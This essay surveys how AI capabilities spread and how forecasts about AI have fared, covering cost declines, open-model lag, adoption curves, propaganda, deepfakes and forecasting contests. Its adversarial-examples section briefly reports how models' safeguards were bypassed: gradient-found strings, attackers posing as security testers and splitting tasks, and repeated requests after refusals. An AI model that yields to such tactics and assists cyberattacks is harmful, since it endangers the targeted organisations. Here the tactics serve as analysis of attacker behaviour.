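A cyberattack is more like a test than most office work is. The agent can usually check whether it has gained access, it can try again after a failure, and one success may be enough to do damage. A coding assistant that fails four times out of five may waste more time than it saves, but an attacker with the same failure rate could still be dangerous. Security staff therefore have good reason to act on a successful simulated attack before anyone has shown that the agent can repeat it reliably.

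## From possible to common

Before a useful capability becomes common, its price usually has to fall. Developers may also release models that anyone can download, and software companies may add the capability to products people already have. Employers then have to reorganise work around it, the law has to allow it, and people have to want it. Researchers can measure prices and model releases fairly well but have much weaker evidence about the later steps.

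### Falling prices

Epoch AI tracked how the price of reaching a given score changed over time on six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. For other benchmarks and scores, the fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The fastest declines were the most recent, so Epoch AI is less sure that they will last.

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore’s Law*, found much slower declines. The price of economy models halved every 1.10 years, and the price of mid-range models halved every 1.55 years. If prices halve every H years, they fall each year by a factor of

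2^(1/H)

which is 1.9 for economy models and 1.6 for mid-range ones.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, also found that the price of a given level of performance had fallen remarkably fast. They add that much of the progress on hard benchmarks came from models that cost more to run. A new ability may therefore be expensive when it first appears, even as older abilities get cheaper.

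Some researchers measure the cost of a correct answer instead:

cost of a correct answer = cost of each attempt / chance of success

A model that costs 2 cents per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time costs 10 cents per correct answer. *The Price of Progress* cites estimates by Erol and colleagues that the cost per correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500 and 3.23-fold a year on AIME 2024, two sets of competition mathematics problems.

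| Estimate | Yearly fall | Price after one year of a job that costs $100 now |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, fastest decline | 900-fold | $0.11 |
| Epoch AI, GPT-4's level on science questions | 40-fold | $2.50 |
| Erol and colleagues, MATH 500 | 24.5-fold | $4.08 |
| Epoch AI, slowest decline | 9-fold | $11 |
| Erol and colleagues, AIME 2024 | 3.23-fold | $31 |
| Du, economy models | 1.9-fold | $53 |
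| Du, mid-range models | 1.6-fold | $64 |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each estimate holds constant. Epoch AI keeps the score fixed. Du follows a tier of the market, and the price alone doesn't show that this year's economy model is usually better than last year's. A company with one unchanging task should expect price declines closer to Epoch AI's figures, while a company that always buys the latest mid-range model will see its prices fall more slowly.

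The price per token can also be a poor guide to the price of a job, because some models use more tokens than others. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, compared the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek charged 23% less for each token its model wrote, but more than twice as much for each new token it read. Across seven benchmarks, DeepSeek's model cost between 53% less and 41% more in total than OpenAI's.

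Further cuts in model prices eventually save little if a person still has to check the work. Suppose a task costs $15 in model fees and $50 in staff time. If the fees fell 40-fold, the total would drop from $65 to about $50, and a free model would save only another 38 cents.

### How far open models lag

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Companies can run it privately or compete to sell access to it. The developer can't withdraw the model or stop people from removing its safeguards.

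Epoch AI measured how far open models trailed the frontier between January and May 2026. For each day, it took the open model with the highest ECI and found the most recent date when the best model overall was not significantly better. The average lag was four months.

This is a generous standard, because an open model counts as having caught up if it beats the older model in just 5% of statistical resamplings of the scores. If its estimated ECI has to be higher than the older model's, the lag grows to six months. The average gap was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, so six months is probably the better estimate. Epoch AI thinks even this method may understate the gap, partly because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks.

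CAISI's results show how much the choice of benchmark matters. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported for V4 Pro, the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own set, which included private tests, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks before seeing the results.

On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triple a model's odds of solving a task, so the difference multiplies the odds by

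3^(460/200) ≈ 12.5

On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would be expected to succeed about 93% of the time.

The lag also varies with the kind of task. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the open model GLM-5.2 performed like a four-month-old closed model on 70 short cyberattack tasks. On simulated attacks that required many steps, it performed like one almost seven months old. AISI considers this second comparison weaker because it has fewer long tests. In its internal tests of open models from 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

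Raschka (2026) used another combined index in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* and calculated that the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its developer released the weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had come out. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. A company that will use only American open models therefore waits about three months longer.

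| Measurement | Tests | Lag of leading open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | ECI | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | ECI | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| CAISI, April 2026 | Nine benchmarks in five fields | 8 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3 months |

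An open model can also lead on one task while trailing overall. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research.

In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (June 2026), Dborin extended a trend in a single index and found that open-source models' lag behind the frontier would reach zero on that date. When he repeated the analysis on 18 benchmarks, the average lag was almost flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka found a lag of 93 days. He used a different index, so this isn't an exact test of the prediction, but the 18-benchmark average was clearly the better guide.

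If these lags continue, abilities at today's frontier should reach open models within a year, and may be much cheaper to use by then. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well on AISI's short tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. At advertised prices, tasks that both models always solved cost $0.28 with DeepSeek's model and $12.50 with Anthropic's. The saving was much smaller in AISI's other comparison, where GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

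AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will match the larger jumps in cyber ability that came with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. But dangerous abilities have already reached open models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which the open model GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

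People may not be able to run a model at home even if they can download it. CAISI, for example, ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on data-centre chips. But in 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

### Exposed tasks and observed use

A cheap, available model may still need software that fits it to a particular job. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, estimated how much American work language models could speed up, with and without such software. They used 19,265 tasks from O\*NET, a database of what people do in different occupations. Human raters and GPT-4 sorted the work into three groups:

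- **E1:** a language model alone could cut the time by at least half without lowering quality.
- **E2:** a language model could do this only with additional software.
- **E0:** neither would save that much time, or quality would fall.

The researchers combined the shares of tasks in these groups into three measures:

α = E1

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

ζ = E1 + E2

The human raters considered 15% of tasks exposed to a language model alone (α) and 47% exposed when additional software built on the model was included (ζ). Counting the tasks that need this software at half weight gives 31% (β). GPT-4's ratings gave 14% for α, 35% for β and 56% for ζ. About two-thirds of the tasks that the human raters considered exposed therefore depended on additional software.

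These are estimates of what was technically possible, and Eloundou and colleagues explicitly made no prediction about when people would adopt the technology. They also guessed that actual time savings would be smaller than their ratings implied. The human raters were the researchers and people who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. Few of these raters would have known most of the occupations from experience.

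The raters and GPT-4 agreed on direct exposure 80.8% of the time, but they would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance, because both rated only about one task in seven as directly exposed. Their ratings matched much more closely when the researchers included tasks that needed additional software.

In 2026, Anthropic compared these ratings with records of how people used its Claude models, in a measure it called "observed exposure". A task counts if Eloundou and colleagues rated it feasible and people use Claude for it often enough at work. Fully automated use gets full weight, and use in which a person works with Claude gets half. Anthropic then averages across the tasks in each occupation, weighting each by the time it takes.

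Suppose a worker spends half the day on a task that Claude automates, 30% on one where Claude assists and 20% on one without Claude. The observed exposure is

0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 65%

For computer and mathematical occupations, β was 94% and observed exposure was 33%. Programmers had the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%, while 30% of all workers were in occupations with no observed exposure.

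The gap between 94% and 33% does not show that people do the other 61% of the work without AI. The score counts assistance at half weight, so if people used Claude only as an assistant, 33% would mean it helped with work that takes up 66% of their time. Anthropic also can't see work done with other companies' models, and it leaves out tasks that appear too rarely in its data. But the ratings describe early-2023 technology, so the amount of work that AI could speed up may now be larger.

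The gap also doesn't show how much use will grow. Some tasks that looked feasible may be too hard for the models, while legal restrictions, missing software or the need for human checks may hold back others. Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising drug refills as fully exposed, for example, but Anthropic had never observed Claude doing it. Anthropic expects use to expand towards the theoretical limit. But it also describes an earlier study that identified about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable to offshoring. Ten years later, employment in most of those jobs had grown healthily.

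The ratings were much better at predicting where people would use AI. Tasks rated as feasible accounted for 97% of Claude use, though they make up about half of all tasks.

Effects on employment are harder to find. Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers. The rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022, but this drop was barely statistically significant. Some of these young people may have stayed in their existing jobs or returned to education instead.

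### Extending an adoption curve

Surveys can measure adoption across all AI products. In the US Census Bureau's business survey, the share of firms using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. A forecaster might want to know when the share will reach 50%.

New technologies often spread slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again as fewer non-users remain. A logistic curve describes this pattern:

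share = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

K is the highest share the technology will ever reach, r is the speed of adoption, t is time, and m is the date when the share reaches half of K. If every firm eventually adopts AI, K is 100% and the formula becomes

ln(share / (1 − share)) = r(t − m)

The left side rises from −1.516 at 18% to −1.266 at 22%. This takes eight months, so r is about 0.0313 a month. At 50% the left side is zero, and getting there takes

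1.266 / 0.0313 ≈ 40 months

Half of firms would then be using AI by November 2029. But other curves fit the same two points equally well.

| Assumption | Months from July 2026 to 50% | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve, all firms eventually adopt | 40 | November 2029 |
| Logistic curve, 60% eventually adopt | 57 | April 2031 |
| Logistic curve, 40% eventually adopt | Never | – |
| Straight line | 56 | March 2031 |
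| Same percentage growth every month | 33 | April 2029 |

A logistic curve has three unknowns, so a forecaster with only two data points must assume the ceiling to fit the curve. Two points also cannot show whether adoption is speeding up or slowing down.

Small errors in the survey also change the projection a lot. If the true shares were 17% and 23%, the first curve in the table would reach half of firms after 26 months. If they were 19% and 21%, it would take 85 months. All four shares are within one percentage point of the reported figures.

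More surveys would narrow the range, although the early part of a logistic curve gives little information about its ceiling. Even a good forecast of this share would leave out how much firms use AI, because a company where one employee sometimes asks a chatbot for help counts the same as one that has rebuilt its business around agents.

### The case for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades. They distinguish inventing a method, building useful products with it, getting people to use the products, and adapting organisations and laws to them. Better models speed up the first, but the others also depend on how quickly people and institutions can change.

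They compare AI with electricity. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. Large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and production lines and trained workers for the new arrangement.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI even more slowly in work where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool that the medical software company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An independent test found that it missed two-thirds of cases. Failures like this give hospitals a reason to demand evidence that a new system works on their own patients before they rely on it.

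Narayanan and Kapoor also question claims that generative AI is spreading unusually fast. Their stronger objection is that it assists with only a small share of work. Researchers who surveyed American adults found that 40% had used it by August 2024, but estimated that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The same researchers found that personal computers had reached just 20% of adults three years after their launch. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive, while chatbots are cheap or free. But the low price helps explain why AI spreads faster and gives no reason to expect it to slow down.

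People who expect faster diffusion can point out that AI reaches most users through devices they already own. One general-purpose model can also do many jobs, so an employee who uses a chatbot to write emails can try it on a spreadsheet without waiting for another product. When the chatbot's provider upgrades the model, every customer can get the improvement at once.

TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* reports evidence of fast upgrades. The data come from Vercel, which gives software developers access to models from many companies. Use of a typical model peaked within four weeks of its launch, and Vercel put a model's half-life at about six weeks. But some older models remained popular, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which was still among the most widely used when it was about a year old.

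Agents could also reduce the work needed to introduce AI. An agent that can operate a company's existing programs may not need a special version of each one, and it can write some of the missing software. Eloundou and colleagues suggested in 2023 that language models might help build the tools that make them more useful.

Vercel's customers already use AI and can switch models by changing a setting, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what a law firm or factory that has never used AI will do. The Census figures are better evidence about new users, and they rose by only four percentage points in eight months. Agents may remove technical obstacles, but they can't grant regulatory approval or take legal responsibility for a mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore probably right about hospitals and other closely regulated workplaces. Their comparison with electricity applies much less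 well to software development, because developers can adopt a new model in days and undo the change if it fails.

Measuring how many working hours involve AI, and how much work people delegate to it completely, would test the argument for decades of slow change better than counting users. If both rose quickly outside the software industry, that argument would be much weaker.

### AI-written propaganda

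Researchers showed that language models could write persuasive propaganda before there was good evidence that anyone was using them to do so on a large scale. In December 2021, Goldstein and colleagues ran an experiment with more than 8,000 American adults, published as *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024). Some participants read real articles from covert propaganda campaigns, and others read articles GPT-3 had written on the same subjects. Participants then said whether they agreed with the main claim.

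| Article | Agreed with its main claim |
|---|---|
| None | 24.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| Written by GPT-3 | 43.5% |

When a person edited the prompts or discarded the worst articles, GPT-3's propaganda was about as persuasive as the original propaganda. The experiment showed that AI could replace much of the writing, but it could not show whether propagandists would want it to or whether anyone would read the articles.

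*Generative propaganda* (Wack et al., 2025) examines an actual campaign by a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. The site began using generative AI in September 2023, 21 months after Goldstein's experiment, and then published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found articles from after the change about as persuasive as earlier ones.

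The earlier experiment was therefore a good guide to what the technology could do for a propagandist. In practice, the main benefit was a larger supply of articles that were no less persuasive than before. Wack and colleagues compared one site before and after it adopted AI, so other changes at the site could explain part of the increase. They also did not show that the campaign changed more people's minds, since a site can publish twice as many articles without attracting more readers.

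### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

Deepfakes are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI. By 2024 they were good enough to deceive people, and many commentators expected them to disrupt that year's elections. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 political uses of AI from around the world that the magazine WIRED had collected. They found no intention to deceive in half of the cases, such as those in which candidates had used AI to translate speeches. They judged that people could have made most of the deceptive material cheaply without AI.

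Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation about elections, politics and social issues that its fact-checkers rated during major elections that year.

Neither source gives a complete count. WIRED's collection contains only cases that people noticed and reported, and Meta's figure covers only material that fact-checkers reviewed. Convincing fakes and private messages are the most likely to be missing. Kapoor and Narayanan also have a stake in their findings, which support their broader argument that AI diffuses slowly. But the evidence is good enough to reject the prediction that deepfakes would dominate political deception in 2024.

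Lack of demand is a plausible explanation. Someone who wants to mislead voters can give a real photograph a false caption, which takes seconds and may work just as well. A candidate's supporters often share a claim without asking for convincing footage.

Fraud can require more realism. In early 2024, criminals used a video call with deepfaked colleagues to persuade an employee of the engineering company Arup to transfer about $25 million. The employee had to believe that particular people were speaking, which a miscaptioned photograph could not have achieved. The 2024 elections are therefore weak evidence about deepfakes in fraud, and may also be a poor guide to later elections with cheaper tools.

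### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. In a well-known demonstration, researchers changed a picture of a panda so little that people could not see the difference, and a model classified it as a gibbon. They used the formula

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇L)

x is the original image and x′ is the altered one. L measures the model's error, and its gradient, ∇L, shows how a small change to each pixel would affect that error. The attacker changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error, and ε sets the size of the change.

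Researchers have published thousands of papers on such attacks and on defences against them. In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, Apruzzese and colleagues (2022) asked how much this work resembled actual crime. They examined phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords, that had confused a commercial AI detector. The attackers had used simple tricks, such as blurring or cropping a company's logo. Unlike calculating a gradient, blurring a logo requires no expertise and no access to the model or a good substitute for it.

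Apruzzese and colleagues could have missed some sophisticated attackers, because the pages came from one detector and a subtle attack is harder to recognise than a blurred logo. Their evidence still supports the narrower conclusion that attackers had little reason to use gradients when simpler methods worked.

Newer attacks on language models follow a similar pattern. In 2023, researchers used gradients to find seemingly nonsensical strings that made models ignore their safety rules. Two years later, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in attacks on about 30 organisations. The group got around the safeguards by claiming to run legitimate security tests and splitting the work into harmless-looking steps. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some cyber tasks, AISI's testers only had to repeat the request a few times.

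Attackers started to manipulate AI models once the models could do valuable work, so anyone who concluded in 2022 that criminals would not bother would have been wrong. The best-documented cases relied on ordinary language. Researchers who studied adversarial examples were right to warn that models could be fooled, but the methods in their papers were a poor guide to how criminals would do it.

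## How research-based forecasts have turned out

Since 2021, several groups have collected numerical forecasts about AI and later compared them with what happened. Most of these forecasters underestimated benchmark scores. Their record on the use of AI is more mixed. For example, they badly underestimated AI companies' revenue but overestimated how much the public would worry about AI. In almost every case, the people who scored the forecasts had also chosen the questions, and some scored their own forecasts.

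### The MATH forecasts of 2021

In August 2021, the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set up a contest to predict scores on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of secondary-school competition problems that the group had released. The forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions, and Steinhardt scored the results himself.

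When the forecasts were made, the best model solved 6.9% of the MATH problems. The forecasters expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022 and just over 50% by 2025. Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in* that the actual score on 30 June 2022 was 50.3%. The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects. They expected a score of 57%, and the best model scored 68%. Video recognition improved somewhat faster than they expected. They overestimated progress only on images altered to fool the model.

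The MATH miss was partly bad luck. Google published Minerva, the model that scored 50.3%, on the day the forecasts fell due. If Google had published it a day later, the record would still have been about 7% and the forecasters would have looked too optimistic. But luck doesn't explain the next year's miss, when the best score was 69.6% and the original forecast was 21%.

Hypermind's software also limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express. But Steinhardt paid about $2,500 for a separate prediction from a respected forecasting team whose software had no such limits. The team gave only about a one in four chance that the MATH score would be above 50.3% even in 2026.

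Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for two benchmarks for June 2023. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), he reports that both results were close to the middle of the range he had predicted. He ranked himself about level with the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and ahead of the other groups he compared. He was judging his own forecasts, and on only two benchmarks, but the ranking suggests that forecasters can learn from a large error.

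A contest's rules also affect which forecasts count as correct. A paper published soon after the 2023 deadline reported that GPT-4 scored 84.3% on MATH when it could run code. The contest excluded calculators, so that result would not have counted. Forecasting what AI could do with ordinary tools would have required a different question.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panels

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran a larger tournament in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI and climate, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of prediction. The Institute wrote the 172 questions and has scored the 38 whose answers are now known. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to what happened in AI.

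| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups were too pessimistic, but the four failures were not independent. All four results depended on the same kind of model, so anyone who underestimated language models in general would have been wrong about all of them.

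The participants underestimated some technologies, but specialists overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024. They expected 0.60 million tonnes, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a simple program that extended the existing trend, partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly.

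In late 2025 the Institute also asked its standing panel of experts about LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, matching the median forecast for the end of 2030.

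The Institute warns that the benchmark's problems change, so later scores could be lower. A reader also pointed out below the article that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. On a 15-problem test, the expert forecast was equivalent to about two problems, three fewer than GPT-5.2 solved. The 95% Wilson interval for five out of 15 is 15% to 58%, which only just excludes the forecast. The experts were probably too pessimistic, but this result alone can't show by how much.

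### Test scores and revenue in 2025

The clearest comparison between capability and use comes from a survey by AI Digest, in which 421 people made predictions for the end of 2025. Most were early in their careers in AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. AI Digest ran the survey, and then analysed the results with Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. These are the main results in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*:

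| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, research tasks in machine learning (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security problems | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.625% |

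These forecasters predicted benchmark results more accurately than the earlier groups, but they were predicting only a year ahead. Some also had a much better baseline, because they answered the survey after OpenAI's o3 had raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%.

The overestimate on SWE-bench Verified may be due more to flaws in the test than to the forecasters' judgment. Based on OpenAI's later audit, a model that solved only the sound problems would have scored at most 83.6%, which is below the forecast. Epoch AI had earlier doubted that bad questions held scores down, because it estimated that 5% to 10% of the questions had errors.

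Many forecasters assumed that the companies' revenue would double or triple, but their combined revenue grew almost fivefold, from about $6.4 billion. The survey had given an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but even tripling the correct figure would have produced only $19.2 billion. One participant reviewed her own answers on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI. Her revenue forecast was also much too low, and her benchmark forecasts were somewhat too high.

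Revenue is an imperfect measure of use, because it can rise quickly when a small number of programmers spend heavily, even if most workplaces change little. Forecasters haven't always underestimated economic measures. In an earlier Metaculus tournament analysed by Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, participants underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

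### The grading of AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over the work of AI research during 2027. The group has since graded its own predictions by estimating how fast events are moving compared with the scenario:

pace = time the scenario allowed / time it actually took

At a pace of 65%, something the scenario placed a year after publication would take 12/0.65 ≈ 18 months.

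AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (early 2026) put overall progress at about 65% of the pace that AI 2027's numerical predictions implied. That figure weights each category of prediction equally. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, and the group reasonably didn't want one topic to dominate.

One of the grades also depends on which version of the forecast is used. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace in the forecasting group's original model, but only 0.66 times the pace in the graph the group published. The two figures differ because the graph contained an error. Readers in 2025 saw the graph, so the lower grade is the fairer measure of what the group told them.

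*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) later revised the pace to between 70% and 90%, with about 75% as a working figure. Part of the increase may come from the group no longer grading older predictions, including the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025. One of those forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, but the best model reached 74.5%.

The group expected the largest AI company to have annual revenue of $38 billion by September 2026, but Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Its least accurate numerical forecast was for public concern, which hardly rose in the survey the group had chosen. In the scenario, China's government consolidated the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the group has seen no sign of this.

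AI's effect on the speed of AI research is also behind the scenario's schedule. One of the graders explained in a comment at Second Thoughts that this grade is low mostly because the group now thinks AI was helping researchers less in early 2025 than it had believed. The scenario's starting level was therefore too high, so the low grade doesn't necessarily mean that progress since then has been slow.

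If the 75% pace continues, the group calculates that an AI company will be able to replace its human programmers by mid-2027. At 60%, this would happen in early 2028. Both dates assume that a scenario that was roughly right about 2025 will also be right about later years. The early part of the scenario mostly extends trends that were already under way, while the later part depends on AI greatly accelerating its own development. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views of long-term risks, so the scenario's accuracy about 2025 is weak evidence for the rest of it.

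### Todd's comparison of forecasters

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* compared his own predictions with those of several other groups. Todd, a writer who had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030, concluded that superforecasters and the general public had been the most pessimistic about AI progress. AI experts had done better but still underestimated its pace. Todd chose the comparisons and did the scoring, though some of the questions came from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

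Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% by 2030, but the best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, but he reports a score of 53% at the end of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's figure was 33%, and the difference may come from the changing problem set.

He attributes his errors partly to how he read low scores. He had treated a rise from 2% to 4% as tiny, when it can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. The curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index supports this. Progress on that curve is proportional to the change in

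ln(score / (1 − score))

which rises by 0.71 between 2% and 4%, by 0.81 between 10% and 20%, and by only 0.20 between 10% and 12%.

Forecasts about mathematics were the furthest off. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved one of these problems in September 2026. Todd had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Mathematicians have not yet confirmed the proof, so it is too early to score that question.

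Forecasts about AI use were closer. Most people on the panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may prove too high. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

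Todd's title is therefore fair for benchmark forecasts but too broad for AI's effects on the economy. He is also generous to the heads of AI companies in calling them only a little too optimistic. He writes that their six-month predictions took six to 18 months to come true. At 18 months, progress is a third as fast as predicted, much slower than the pace *AI 2027* was graded at.

Predictions in words are harder to score than any of these. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) describes the blogger's forecast that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By August she had decided she was wrong, but when she checked, she found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed.

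### Can AI systems predict scientific advances?

A reader might ask an AI system, instead of people, which results will come next. CUSP, a benchmark from the University of Oxford, Stanford University and others, tests such forecasts on 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave six models four kinds of question about these advances. They took most of the advances from leading journals and popular AI papers, and an AI system helped check the questions.

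The models were good at choosing the method behind an advance from a list. GPT-5.4 picked the right one 79.2% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. But when asked whether an advance would happen, GPT-5.4 was right 49.1% of the time and the best models 52.6%, about the same as the 50% expected from guessing.

For these yes-or-no questions, the researchers paired real results with altered versions. One real result was that certain drugs could strengthen morphine's pain relief in mice without worsening its effects on breathing. GPT-5.4 predicted that this would not happen, then answered yes to an altered version in which the pain relief did not improve.

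The near-chance result may be weaker evidence about foresight than it seems, because GPT-5.4 scored only 50.3% even on advances from before its training data ended, when it could have read the answers. The questions may depend on fine details of wording or on facts the model has trouble recalling.

Wu and colleagues also compared people with GPT-4o on 100 advances in AI, giving both the same background material.

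| Question | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Will it happen? | 73.0% correct | 52.5% correct |
| Which method will work? | 67.0% correct | 40.0% correct |
| When? (1 = exact month) | 0.65 | 0.54 |

The people answered after many of the advances had already happened. The researchers told them to skip any they recognised, but news they only partly remembered could still have helped them. GPT-4o is also an old model, and GPT-5.4 was much better at identifying methods on the full benchmark. The comparison shows that people can predict some advances in AI better than a 2024 model can, but it didn't test their predictions in biology or physics.

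All six models predicted dates that were too late, with median errors from four months to more than two years. Some of this lateness was inevitable, because CUSP includes only advances that had happened by March 2026, and a forecaster who didn't know that would sensibly have allowed for later dates. A separate question about the future avoids this problem. The researchers asked when AI would reach 83% on a version of OSWorld, and every model gave a date later than May 2026, when Claude Opus 4.8 reached that score.

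AI systems are much better at predicting general events. One won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The article also reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found AI had matched superforecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that the best forecasters are usually specialised systems, and that researchers don't yet know how well these systems do on less conventional questions. Wu and colleagues did not test specialised systems, which may predict research better than the models in CUSP.

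### How to weigh a new finding

Neither experts nor AI systems can reliably answer this, so a reader has to estimate the chances step by step. For example, a new paper might report that an AI system can prepare a small company's accounts. The inputs below are invented for illustration.

| Step | Chance, if the steps above hold | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The result is sound | 0.85 | 85% |
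| Later models do the task with useful reliability within two years | 0.80 | 68% (possible) |
| That reliability holds in real work | 0.60 | 41% (useful) |
| Use becomes common | 0.30 | 12% (common) |

The final figure is

0.85 × 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.30 ≈ 0.12

Here, "possible" requires the system to be reliable in tests, not just to succeed once under some conditions. The forecast of common use also needs a definition and a date, such as use by a quarter of small companies within five years.

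Each input has to assume that the earlier steps have succeeded. The 0.30 is the chance that companies adopt a system that already works in real offices. The chance of common use as estimated from today is about 0.12, which already includes the risk that the earlier steps fail. Using 0.12 in the last row would count that risk twice and produce a forecast of 5%.

The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the paper is wrong but a later system learns to do the accounts anyway. If there is a 50% chance of that when the paper is wrong, the 15% of cases in which it is wrong add 0.15 × 0.50 = 7.5 points. The chance that AI can do the task within two years then rises from 68% to about 76%.

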